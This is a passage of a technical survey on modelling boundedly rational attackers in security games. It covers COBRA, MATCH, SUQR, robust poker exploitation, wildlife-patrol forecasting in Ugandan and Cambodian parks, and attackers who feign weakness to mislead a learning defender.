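x′ = α · ½ + (1 − α) · x,

where x is the true coverage of A and α is the strength of the bias, which should shrink as the attacker watches for longer. In the original example, where the attacker gains what the defender loses, an attacker with an α of 0.25 would see a coverage of 0.72 as 2/3. The defender could then guard A 72% of the time, still draw the attack to A, and lose 2.22 instead of 2.67. But an attacker who saw the coverage correctly would go to B, and the defender would lose 2.89. This half of COBRA is itself an attacker model, and it can be wrong like any other.

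### Tying the defender's loss to the attacker's

COBRA's cutoff is abrupt. In the example, the defender loses 7 if the attacker mistakenly goes to B and this lowers the attacker's payoff by slightly more than ε. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) replaces the cutoff with MATCH, a method that limits the defender's loss from a mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss from it.

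Let q be the attacker's best target, and let U_j and D_j be the expected payoffs of the attacker and the defender from an attack on target j. MATCH finds the coverage with the highest guaranteed payoff γ for the defender when the attacker chooses q, subject to

β · (U_q − U_j) ≥ γ − D_j

for every target j that isn't fully covered. The left side is β times what the attacker gives up by choosing j instead of q. The right side is how far the defender's payoff then falls below γ. If β is 1, the defender never loses more from a mistake than the attacker does. If β is 0, the guarantee is the same as under the minimax plan, and if β is very large, the result is the standard Stackelberg plan.

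In the example with β = 1, the limit allows coverage of 0.47 at A. An attacker who goes to B instead of A gives up 2.4, and the defender loses an extra 2.4.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Loss from an attack on A | Loss from an attack on B | Average loss if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | 0.67 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| COBRA, ε = 1, no anchoring | 0.58 | 2.5 | 7 | 4.20 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.76 |
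| Minimax | 0.33 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If λ is 0.5, the best possible plan loses 3.75, so MATCH comes very close without using any estimate of λ. That is partly luck, and if λ is 2, COBRA does better, with an average loss of 3.04 compared with 3.22 for MATCH.

In games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, neither method changes the defender's plan. Any mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 raises the defender's by 1, so MATCH's limit is always satisfied. Pita and colleagues proved in 2010 that COBRA without anchoring also gives the minimax plan in such games.

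MATCH still needs the attacker's payoffs, and β relates them to the defender's, so both have to be on a common scale. If the analyst doubled the attacker's values to 16 and 8, a best responder would behave as before, but MATCH with β = 1 would raise the coverage of A from 0.47 to 0.52. The choice of units therefore matters for β much as it does for λ.

### Fitted models against robust plans

A series of experiments with the same basic design compared these methods. Participants played the attacker in an online game with eight gates and three guards, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles International Airport. The screen showed each gate's reward and penalty for both sides and the probability that it was guarded. Each participant picked a gate, and the researchers compared how well different coverage plans did against these choices.

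In the first of these experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games, and some of them saw little or nothing of the defender's strategy. Pita and colleagues found that COBRA earned the defender significantly more than earlier methods did when it combined near-optimal replies with anchoring.

In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues reported in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that new methods based on models of human choice beat COBRA, the leading contender. The best of them was BRQR, which plans against a quantal response attacker. In the extended study, Yang and colleagues tested seven sets of payoffs, each with at least 80 online workers per plan. BRQR did significantly better than COBRA in five of them, with no significant difference in the other two, and it beat the minimax plan in all seven.

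COBRA's abrupt cutoff was part of the problem. In one game, a target offered the attacker a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. COBRA treated it as too unattractive to matter and guarded it at most 5% of the time, but about 10% of participants chose it, and the defender lost 6 whenever they succeeded. BRQR gives every target some chance of being chosen, so it guarded such targets more. Its worst result against any individual participant was generally better than COBRA's, even though COBRA was designed to limit the worst case.

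MATCH reversed the ranking a year later. Pita and colleagues compared it with BRQR on 104 sets of payoffs, using 363 participants and 8,823 games. They reported that MATCH did significantly better on 44 sets and BRQR on 6, with no significant difference on the other 54. They left β at 1 throughout, without tuning it.

BRQR lost mainly because its model predicted badly. In 83 of the 100 newly selected sets of payoffs, a statistical test rejected its forecast of how participants would divide among the gates. Pita and colleagues then fitted λ separately for each of 15 sets in which MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value from one set of payoffs could be badly wrong for another. Even with the new values, BRQR lost in eight sets and tied in seven, and the test rejected its forecasts in all 15, because the model itself had the wrong form.

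### A different account of what attackers weigh

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, changed the form in 2013. They kept the noise of quantal response but dropped the assumption that attackers calculate expected value. In their model, subjective utility quantal response or SUQR, the attacker scores target i as

V_i = w₁x_i + w₂R_i + w₃P_i,

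where x_i is its coverage, R_i is the attacker's reward for success and P_i is the penalty for capture, written as a negative number. V_i then replaces λU_i in the logit rule. The attacker adds up three impressions of the target instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who had played ten games:

w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37, w₃ = 0.15.

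With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage deter attackers about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. Under SUQR, that extra coverage reduces the odds of an attack by 63% at every target. In the expected-value model, the effect depends on the target's reward and penalty. With a λ of 0.76, the same extra coverage reduces the odds by 78% at a target with a reward and penalty of 10, but by only 14% at a target where both are 1.

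In a separate set of 100 games, SUQR's forecasts passed the statistical test in 51%, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the formula reduced SUQR's pass rate to 44%.

The researchers then compared a plan based on SUQR with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. Across all the experiments in their paper, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which each plan did significantly better than the other.

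| Attackers | Targets | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, same weights | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, same weights | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, refitted weights | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first row reversed the 2012 result. That outcome would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good, since 14 coin tosses give 13 or more heads only about once in 1,100 tries. But much of the gain came from the new description of what attackers weigh, which MATCH can also use. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the attacker's loss in MATCH by V_i and used SUQR to choose β, SUQR's lead shrank to 5 against 3, with 14 undecided. This version of MATCH relied on the same fitted weights as SUQR, so it was no longer an alternative to modelling the attacker.

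### Intelligence experts as attackers

Online workers may be poor stand-ins for terrorists, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the eight-gate experiment with 27 current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. The experts chose somewhat better, with a λ of 0.91 in the ordinary quantal response model, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. If one of two targets is worth a point more than the other, the model predicts that an expert will pick it 71% of the time and an online worker 68%.

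The plan based on SUQR did better than the standard perfect-rationality plan in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better in 19. Its weights came from online workers, so the model had some value even for people it wasn't fitted to. The results are also strong evidence that professional training doesn't guarantee optimal choices, at least in this game.

The evidence that SUQR beats MATCH is much weaker. If each of the nine decided sets were a coin toss, SUQR would win at least six about a quarter of the time. The same 27 people also played every set, so the results aren't independent. The experts' weights were −11.0 for coverage, 0.54 for reward and 0.35 for penalty, so they gave penalties much more weight than the online workers did. A plan using the experts' weights might have done better, but the researchers had too little access to the experts to test one.

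The games with 24 targets support the same conclusion. SUQR's lead over MATCH was modest with weights from the eight-target games and grew when Nguyen and colleagues refitted the weights to 388 choices in the larger game. A fitted model seems preferable to a robust plan when its data come from similar people in a similar situation. Without such data, MATCH did about as well as SUQR against the experts.

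These experiments leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Participants saw the exact coverage and payoffs and had to attack something, whereas a real attacker has to find out the coverage, may give up or wait, and often plans with others over months. In the 2012 experiment, a lost point cost 15 cents at most, and nobody had to pay if the total fell below zero. We don't know whether facing prison or death would make people calculate more carefully or just weigh the risks differently. The experts knew more about security than the other participants, but they didn't face those penalties either.

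The researchers also removed participants who missed an obviously best gate in a test game, which is sensible in an experiment but excludes the most careless attackers. For the main comparisons with MATCH, they chose many payoffs because the competing methods recommended different coverage. In the four sets that Pita and colleagues took from earlier work, the coverage recommended by BRQR and MATCH differed by at most 12.6 percentage points at any gate. A defender therefore can't judge from the number of wins how much the choice of method would matter at a typical airport.

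### Insurance against broken ties

Some of the standard plan's poor results may have little to do with human psychology. In the chemical store example, the predicted loss of 2 depends on an indifferent attacker choosing A. But a quantal response attacker is just as likely to choose B, so the defender loses 5 on average, even if λ is very large.

*Beyond Best Response* shows that this problem is common. Optimal Stackelberg plans tend to produce ties because the defender usually shifts coverage until several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. The paper's main example is a simulated network of 16 computers, where the defender decides which machines to back up with decoys. Under the standard plan, five of the machines were exactly tied for the attacker. The defender's predicted payoff under that plan was −76.92, but the payoff against simulated quantal response attackers was about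 −77.4.

A plan that expected noisy choices did better than the standard plan in all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, which ranged from 0.5 to 50. The defender gained 0.03 to 0.49 points, even when the assumed λ was a hundred times too high or too low. The same held in the other three games tested, for 144 combinations in all. The gap was far larger in one of those games because nine tied targets had very different values for the defender. The standard plan's expected payoff there was −63.1, but its actual payoff was about −80.

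The paper describes the quantal response plan as insurance because the defender gives up a little in exchange for protection. The plan also protected against some attackers who don't follow the logit rule. The researchers tested a plan designed for a λ of 2 against 18 simulated attackers, including some with normally distributed errors and some who were satisfied with any nearly optimal target. It beat the standard plan against 12 of them, practically tied against two and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 against four. Those four attackers picked one exact best response, either every time or except when they occasionally chose at random.

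The paper's abstract reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from separate tests with rescaled payoffs. In the main game, the gains were under 1% of the payoff. All the attackers were simulated. The experiments also left out MATCH and COBRA, which matters because a plan can avoid depending on ties without modelling noise. In the chemical-store example with λ = 2, the best plan loses 2.92, COBRA with ε = 1 loses 3.04 and the standard plan loses 5, so nearly all of the benefit comes from not relying on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour.

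### Exploiting a weak opponent without risking too much

A defender can also decide in advance how much to risk on a model. Researchers have developed this idea mainly in poker, where a program can collect far more data than any port can. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, first built programs that each played the best response they could find to a model of one opponent, typically based on five million hands. Each program won heavily against that opponent and usually lost to others.

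Johanson and colleagues then assumed that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 1 it is a best response to the model, and at p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, so the choice of p determines how much the program risks if the model is wrong. They proved that no strategy with the same limit on its worst-case loss does better against the model than the restricted Nash response.

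The table shows results from a simple form of Texas hold'em against A60, a program with serious weaknesses, and seven other programs. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The researchers chose p so that the restricted response would lose about 100 at worst.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average winnings against the other seven |
|---|---|---|
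| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 51 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did, and gave up 44 against the others. In poker, a little extra risk allows a large gain, and each further increase in risk adds less.

The original two-target game has no such favourable trade-off. If the defender accepts a worst-case loss of up to 2.67 + ρ, coverage of A can rise to 2/3 + ρ/4, which reduces the loss to a coin-tossing attacker by ρ/2. Each extra 0.1 of accepted worst-case loss therefore reduces the loss to a coin-tosser by 0.05, however much the defender has already risked.

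A poker model of this kind is a fixed strategy, but an attacker in a security game responds to the coverage, and most security games aren't zero-sum. Damer and Gini address games that aren't zero-sum in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, with a method whose two settings are the player's confidence in a prediction and a safety margin for the worst case.

In a repeated game, the permitted risk can change over time. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied strategies for repeated zero-sum games with a safety allowance that depends on an opponent model and the match history. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, defined safe exploitation as trying to take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

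A defender can offset such risks with gains from an opponent's earlier mistakes. In the example with the original two targets and the third one worth 1, the minimax plan leaves the third unguarded. If the attacker hits it, the defender loses 1 instead of the 2.67 that the plan allows, and is 1.67 ahead. Guarding A throughout the next attack period could lose at most 1.33 more than the minimax plan would, so the defender can bet once that the attacker is choosing at random. The total loss over the two attacks is then at most 5, compared with 5.33 for two attacks by a best responder against the minimax plan. An attacker who hit the third target on purpose, to draw the guard away from B, would gain less than by playing well both times.

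With only A and B, the attacker can't make a mistake of this kind, because the defender loses 2.67 under the minimax plan whichever target the attacker chooses. The defender therefore has to accept at least a small risk before profiting from a weak attacker. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to keep that risk close to zero on average in repeated zero-sum games. It combines minimax play with regret minimisation, a family of learning methods that move towards whatever would have worked best so far.

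All these guarantees depend on knowing the worst case. In large games, researchers can often only approximate an equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy as the floor instead. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a program that proposes new strategies from the opponent's observed behaviour and calculates how badly each could do before using it. This works only for games small enough to solve completely, and it requires correct payoffs, which a defender who has to guess what an attacker wants may not have.

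A defender can apply the same kind of limit to experiments on the attacker. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires the worst-case payoff of every strategy, including those meant only to gather information, to stay above a fixed value. In the two-target example, estimating λ at a coverage of 0.8 risks 0.53 more per attack than the minimax plan. If the defender accepts only half that extra risk, coverage can't exceed 0.73, and an equally accurate estimate takes about 360 attacks instead of 100 when λ is 0.5.

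## Updating the model from real attacks: poaching patrols

A port may never have the hundred attacks needed to estimate λ in the two-target example, but a large wildlife park can have that many in a season. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports that rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park recorded 2,602 cases of poaching over six years, counting each square kilometre at most once a quarter. Many poachers set wire snares and leave. Rangers patrol the park month after month, remove the snares they find and record the locations. A defender can therefore fit a model, change the patrols and check the model's forecast against what rangers find the next season.

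The records miss many snares, because snares are hard to see and rangers find them only where they walk. *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018) reports that rangers reach only about 60% of the protected areas in a year. Suppose poachers attack two areas equally often, but rangers detect 60% of the attacks in the area they patrol heavily and 20% in the other. The records will show three times as much poaching in the heavily patrolled area, and a model fitted to them will send the rangers back there.

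### Poachers who learn from their last attempt

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, is a program for planning ranger patrols. It divides a park into grid cells and treats each cell as a target. Its early versions predicted poachers' choices with SUQR, the noisy-choice model that weighs coverage, reward and penalty separately. The original version gave each poacher different weights.

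In *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues tested such models in an online game with five rounds spread over several weeks. Participants played poachers and placed a snare in one of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger. They knew the coverage, reward and penalty of every cell. The researchers used the minimax plan in the first round, when they had no data, and refitted each model after every round.

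Participants avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose among those with low to moderate coverage, but the first fit of SUQR gave coverage a positive weight, as if guards attracted poachers. A defender who relied on this fit would guard the same cells every day and leave the others open. The researchers therefore added a curve that converts actual coverage into perceived coverage. People treated low and medium probabilities as lower than they were, and high ones as higher. With the values from one of the paper's examples, coverage of 25% is perceived as about 14%.

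Even with this correction, the second round went badly. On one of the two maps, the SUQR plan gave the defender a payoff of −5.26, compared with −0.18 for the minimax plan. The version with different weights for each poacher, on which PAWS was based, did worst overall. The minimax plan had exposed participants to only a few levels of coverage, so their choices revealed little about how they would react to other levels. Adding more participants would not have solved this problem, which also arises in the two-target example at a coverage of 2/3.

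Kar and colleagues also found that participants learned from experience. After a successful attack, they chose a similar cell in the next round 75% of the time, compared with 52% after a failure. The researchers' own model, SHARP, includes this effect. It gives each kind of cell a track record A, which is the average over past rounds of

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures).

SHARP then multiplies the weight on animals by 1 + dA and the weights on coverage and distance by 1 − dA. The factor d rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, which limits the effect of the track record while data are scarce. In the paper's example, a cell where every first-round attack succeeded gains about 1.1 in score, which roughly triples the odds of another attack there.

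SHARP did better than every other plan in all the later rounds. In the second round, SHARP lost 0.10 and SUQR lost 5.26. SHARP was only 0.08 better than minimax in that round, so its main benefit was avoiding SUQR's large loss. SHARP did worse when the researchers set d to 1 from the start.

### Allowing for missed snares

PAWS originally assumed that rangers notice every sign of poaching, that poachers' choices don't depend on what they did before, and that the defender knows how many poachers there are. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, in *CAPTURE* (2016), dropped all three assumptions. In their model, the probability that rangers record poaching in a cell is

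p × c × q,

where p is the probability that poachers attacked the cell, c is its coverage and q is the probability that rangers who go there find the evidence. The attack probability p depends on coverage, on whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period and on features such as animal density, slope and distance to roads. The detection probability q depends on the same physical features.

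Nobody knows which of the apparently empty cells contained snares. If poachers attack half the cells and rangers detect one attack in five, a cell with no finds still has a 44% chance of containing snares. CAPTURE therefore starts with a guess at the weights, calculates the probability that each cell contains undetected snares, and refits the weights to those probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the weights stop changing.

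Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on twelve years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda. They measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. For poaching of large animals such as elephants and hippos, CAPTURE scored 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. A version of CAPTURE that ignored past attacks scored 0.71, which suggests that most of the improvement came from allowing for missed snares.

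### Decision trees instead of a model of choice

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues first tried to improve CAPTURE, then replaced it with INTERCEPT, a set of five decision trees that vote on whether poachers will attack a cell. A decision tree sorts cells by a series of questions about features such as terrain, animals and nearby roads, without representing a poacher who compares targets.

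The researchers scored each model by squaring the share of known attacks it predicted and dividing the result by the share of cells it flagged, so a model that flags every cell scores 1.

| Model | Score on 2014 records | Score on 2015 records |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 3.52 | 1.08 |
| CAPTURE with the previous period's patrols | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| INTERCEPT | 5.83 | 3.46 |

Kar and colleagues describe the 2015 result as a 3.5-fold improvement over CAPTURE, but the scores in the table give a ratio of 3.2 for 2015 and 1.7 for 2014. The middle row is a more relevant comparison for forecasting, because the original CAPTURE uses patrols from the same period as the attacks it predicts. With the previous period's patrols, CAPTURE did worse in 2015 than a model that flags the whole park.

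CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks in as many as 80% of cells, possibly in part because widespread poaching with poor detection produces much the same records as rare poaching with good detection. Similarly, a careless attacker can look like a weakly motivated one. In 2015, rangers also changed how they collected data, which hurt CAPTURE more than INTERCEPT.

The test probably overstates INTERCEPT's large lead. The researchers compared 41 models in 193 variants on these two years, and the best of so many usually owes something to luck. They also removed about 10% of the test data because it contradicted the training data. CAPTURE differs from INTERCEPT in several ways, so its failure isn't a clean test of whether poachers make noisy choices. INTERCEPT's practical advantages are clearer. CAPTURE took about six hours to fit, while a conservation expert could read a decision tree's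 rules and check whether they made sense.

Such a method needs a long record of attacks. Without one, as in Boston, planners can still use a quantal response model.

### Tests in three parks

In the first field test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth spent a month patrolling two areas of about nine square kilometres each. INTERCEPT had flagged both areas, and rangers had rarely visited them. The rangers made 25 finds, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. The finds included a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Excluding trespassing, the rangers made 6 finds, compared with a historical average of about 2.1 a month. Xu and colleagues call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group. Rangers might have found more in any neglected area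 they searched carefully.

In *Taking it for a Test Drive* (2017), Gholami, Ford and colleagues added a comparison group. They used a hybrid model that combines decision trees with a model of how poaching spreads between neighbouring cells and persists over time. The hybrid model rated 5 areas as high risk and 22 as low risk, and the researchers didn't tell the rangers which were which. Over five months, rangers found snares about nine times as often per kilometre in the high-risk areas (15 finds along 130 kilometres) as in the low-risk ones (4 finds along 322 kilometres).

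However, the finds came from only five areas, two of the five rated high-risk and three of the 22 rated low-risk. Five areas chosen at random would include at least two of the areas with finds about 22% of the time. The result is therefore encouraging, but weaker than the ratio suggests.

Rangers continued the test for a total of eight months. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues report 17 finds in high-risk areas and 5 in low-risk areas over all eight. These figures conflict with the earlier ones because they include only 13 finds by the end of April, while the five-month paper reports 19 by the end of March. Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (2018), describe an eight-month test but give the five-month counts. In every version, rangers found more in the high-risk areas, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

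The next model, iWare-E, handled missed snares more simply than CAPTURE. It trains a series of classifiers, each of which keeps every find but ignores reports of "nothing found" from cells where rangers walked less than a certain distance. On 2016 records from Murchison Falls, Gholami and colleagues report a ranking score of 0.93 for the decision-tree version. Xu and colleagues later obtained only 0.68 for the same park and year with a modified version. One possible reason is that the earlier model's inputs included how far rangers walked in the test period, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Gholami and colleagues have issued a corrected version of their paper.

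Such differences made new field tests more important. Xu and colleagues ran them in Murchison Falls and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, where 72 rangers protect 4,300 square kilometres. They chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, divided them into three risk groups and again kept the ratings secret. The table combines the two Murchison trials, which lasted five months in total, and shows the first of two Srepok trials.

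| Park and predicted risk | Cells with poaching | Kilometres walked | Cells with poaching per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 23 of 54 | 269 | 0.86 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 12 of 55 | 115 | 1.04 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 3 of 23 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Srepok, high | 14 of 42 | 104 | 1.35 |
| Srepok, medium | 5 of 40 | 111 | 0.45 |
| Srepok, low | 0 of 36 | 84 | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres per high-risk cell but only about 2 per medium-risk cell, so some of the difference between the groups reflects longer searches. The last column overcorrects for this, because each cell counts only once and extra walking in the same cell adds fewer and fewer new finds. Srepok is better evidence because rangers searched all three groups about equally hard. The second trial there gave the same ranking, and rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells,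 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk ones.

During the first month of the Srepok tests, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. Like the first Queen Elizabeth result, this is a comparison with the past, so some of the increase may have come from other changes in patrolling. The increase is better evidence that the patrols were useful than that the forecasts were accurate.

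### Whether patrols stop poaching or move it

The field tests measured how well the models predict where snares are, but not whether patrols lead poachers to set fewer of them. Rangers rarely catch poachers and probably remove only about a tenth of the snares, so most of the benefit of a patrol has to come from deterrence.

CAPTURE's weights suggest that poachers do react to patrols. For poaching of smaller animals in one of the year's dry seasons, when patrol coverage was ten percentage points higher, the odds of an attack were 7% lower in 2011, about 16% lower in 2013 and 82% lower in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the first real-world evidence that patrols influence poachers. The direction is plausible, and later analysis of Ugandan records also found measurable deterrence. But estimates that vary this much from year to year are little help in predicting the effect of a new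 patrol plan. Rangers also don't choose their routes at random, so some of the association may reflect where they prefer to go.

Deterred poachers may also go elsewhere, and the models make opposite assumptions about whether they do. SUQR divides a fixed number of attacks among the targets, so every attack prevented in one cell moves to another. CAPTURE treats cells separately, and the planning model that Xu and colleagues use places a different poacher in each cell, who can only attack there or do nothing. Suppose two cells each suffer ten attacks a month, and a new patrol halves the odds that a poacher chooses the first. Under SUQR, the first cell has 6.7 attacks and the second has 13.3, so the total stays at 20. If the cells are separate and the patrol halves the attacks in the first, the total falls to 15.

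The field tests can't show which is closer to the truth. In the five-month test, the researchers excluded anything rangers saw outside the chosen areas, which is where displaced poachers would have gone. A better test would assign extra patrols at random and then search the patrolled cells and their neighbours equally hard.

PAWS also plans patrols to maximise the number of attacks that rangers detect. This makes sense if poachers keep coming to the same places. If they react strongly to patrols, the most effective patrol might find very few snares.

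A model that only extrapolates past attacks treats poaching as a game against nature. It can work well while patrols stay roughly as they were when rangers collected the data. Once rangers concentrate on the cells it flags, poachers may leave them, making its predictions out of date. The later PAWS models include the previous period's patrols as an input, so they can pick up poachers' average reaction to the kinds of patrol rangers have already tried. They have much less relevant data when the patrol plan is new. A theory of how attackers choose could then be useful again, even if it predicts ordinary months less accurately.

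### Planning for errors in the forecast

Xu and colleagues made PAWS more cautious by reducing the value of patrolling cells where the forecast was uncertain. They report that this increased snare detection by 30% on average, but that figure comes from their planning model, not from the field tests. The model scored the patrols with the same cautious formula it had used to choose them. The method can also preserve gaps in the records, because rangers have little reason to visit the places they know least about. Xu and colleagues point out that a park could instead use the same uncertainty estimates to send patrols to those places to learn about them.

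They planned to add PAWS within a year to SMART, the software that rangers in more than 800 protected areas use to record their patrols. Those parks could then use PAWS to plan patrols, though not all of them necessarily would. The published field tests cover only Queen Elizabeth, Murchison Falls and Srepok, although an earlier version of PAWS had also guided patrols in south-east Asia.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) combines a more flexible forecast of poaching with protection against the forecast's errors. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data. The model generates possible maps of next month's poaching from the terrain and last month's patrols. On records from Murchison Falls, its average squared error was 23.46, only about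 3% lower than an earlier method's (24.21) and 4% lower than simple linear regression's (24.40).

The planning method made more difference. The defender prepares for the most damaging set of probabilities within a certain distance of the forecast. If the forecast gives a map z the probability p(z), and the defender's payoff under that map is U(z), the most damaging probabilities are proportional to

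p(z) × exp(−γ U(z)).

This is the logit rule with the forecast as its starting point. At γ = 0 the defender trusts the forecast completely, and as γ increases, the defender's plan approaches a plan for the worst case. In the two-target example, an even forecast would give exactly the quantal response attacker, with γ in place of λ. But here the formula represents errors in the forecast, not the choices of poachers who have seen the plan.

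The researchers measured how far each plan fell short of the best possible result. On simulated data and records from Murchison Falls, the robust plan reduced the average shortfall by 62% to 74% compared with a plan that trusted the same forecast. Results were worse when γ was very small or very large. The researchers did not test the plan in a park, and old records can't show how poachers would have responded to patrols that never took place.

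*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) again assumes that attackers respond to the patrols. The patroller chooses a strategy first, and all the attackers then go wherever they can expect to remain undiscovered for longest. This approach needs no record of past attacks, so it suits a newly protected park, but in Murchison Falls it would ignore 2,602 recorded cases of poaching activity.

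## Checking whether an attacker is pretending to be weak

A defender who fits a model to past attacks assumes that the attackers were really trying. An attacker who knows about the model may have a reason not to try. A capable attacker can make the defender estimate a low λ by choosing badly on purpose, or misjudge what they want by going after targets they care little about. More attacks of the same kind only make the defender surer of the wrong conclusion, so collecting more data doesn't help as it would if the record were merely short.

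### The price of a pretence

In the original two-target example, a capable attacker can always gain 2.67 per attack against the minimax plan. Suppose this attacker imitates a λ of 0.1 by choosing between the targets almost at random. A defender who believes the resulting estimate of λ raises the coverage of A to 0.95. While the pretence lasts, the attacker gains only 2.39 per attack, 0.28 less than under the minimax plan. Then the attacker stops pretending, strikes B and gains 3.8.

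That strike gains the attacker 1.13 more than an attack against the minimax plan, which makes up for about four rounds of pretence. If the stakes are the same in every round, a long pretence leaves the attacker worse off. The defender gains whatever the attacker gives up, and is still well ahead after fifty rounds of pretence and one ordinary strike. The danger to the defender comes from uneven stakes, because a strike saved for an occasion when the stakes are ten times larger makes up for about forty rounds.

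A defender can make the bargain worse by limiting how far the coverage may move, whatever the estimate of λ.

| Highest coverage allowed at A | Cost of each round of pretence | Extra gain from one strike | Rounds that one strike repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 4.0 |

The defender can also discourage pretending by waiting longer before trusting the estimate. If the defender first holds coverage at 0.8 for a hundred attacks, the attacker loses about 20 in total by pretending. Even if the defender then raises coverage to 0.95, a single strike makes up for that loss only when its stakes are about eighteen times the usual ones.

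But the attacker may get more than one strike. An attacker with a λ of 0.1 facing a coverage of 0.95 would hit B six times in a row about 4% of the time. A defender who waits for a run that unlikely before returning to the minimax plan loses the extra 1.13 six times, enough to make up for the attacker's losses over 24 rounds of pretending to be weak. The defender is therefore safer returning to a coverage of 2/3 on any day when the stakes are unusually high, without waiting for evidence. This policy's weakness is that the attacker may know better than the defender which days those are.

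### Pretending without ever stopping

Some attackers can profit from pretending to be weak and never dropping the pretence. This can work very well when one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. It doesn't work in the original two-target example, where the gains and losses match exactly. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (2020) that an attacker in such a game gains nothing by steadily imitating a lower λ.

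The example has two targets and one guard. The attacker gains 10 from target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, but never gains anything from target 2. A capable attacker always chooses target 1, so the defender guards it permanently and gets 10, while the attacker gets 1. But the defender would lose 100 if target 2 were attacked while unguarded, so if the attacker starts choosing at random, the defender has to move the guard to target 2. Half the attacks then hit target 1 while it is unguarded. The attacker's average payoff rises to 4.5 and the defender's falls to −9.5.

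An attacker can also fake preferences. In the chemical store example, the defender loses 2 under the standard plan and an honest attacker gains 2.67. The attacker really values A at 8 and B at 4, but could act as if they were worth 6 and 12, the amounts the defender would lose. The defender would then cut the coverage of A from two thirds to one third. At that coverage, the false values make both targets equally attractive, so the attacker can keep hitting A without revealing the deception. The attacker now gains 5.33 and the defender loses 4.

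Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, show that this holds in general. An attacker who is free to imitate any payoffs can do no better than to make the defender play the minimax plan, because the defender won't accept a higher expected loss at the attacked target than at another target that still has guards to spare. This limits how much coverage the attacker can draw away from a favourite target, and the limit is reached when the defender's loss is at its minimax level. In one example with three targets, an honest attacker faces a coverage of one third at each target. False payoffs remove all coverage from the target the attacker wants, which triples the attacker's gain from 1/3 to 1.

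Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. They point out that it is odd, because a defender can compute the minimax plan without knowing anything about the attacker, so all the effort spent on learning the attacker's payoffs was wasted.

As long as the attacker keeps pretending to be weak, the defender's model predicts the attacks correctly, and the plan based on it does at least as well against them as the minimax plan would. This pretence can therefore take away what the defender hoped to gain from modelling, but the loss can exceed the minimax level only if the attacker stops pretending. Gan and colleagues leave this possibility out of their analysis because the change in behaviour would alert the defender, but an attacker who needs only one success may not mind being noticed.

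### Deceiving a defender who keeps learning

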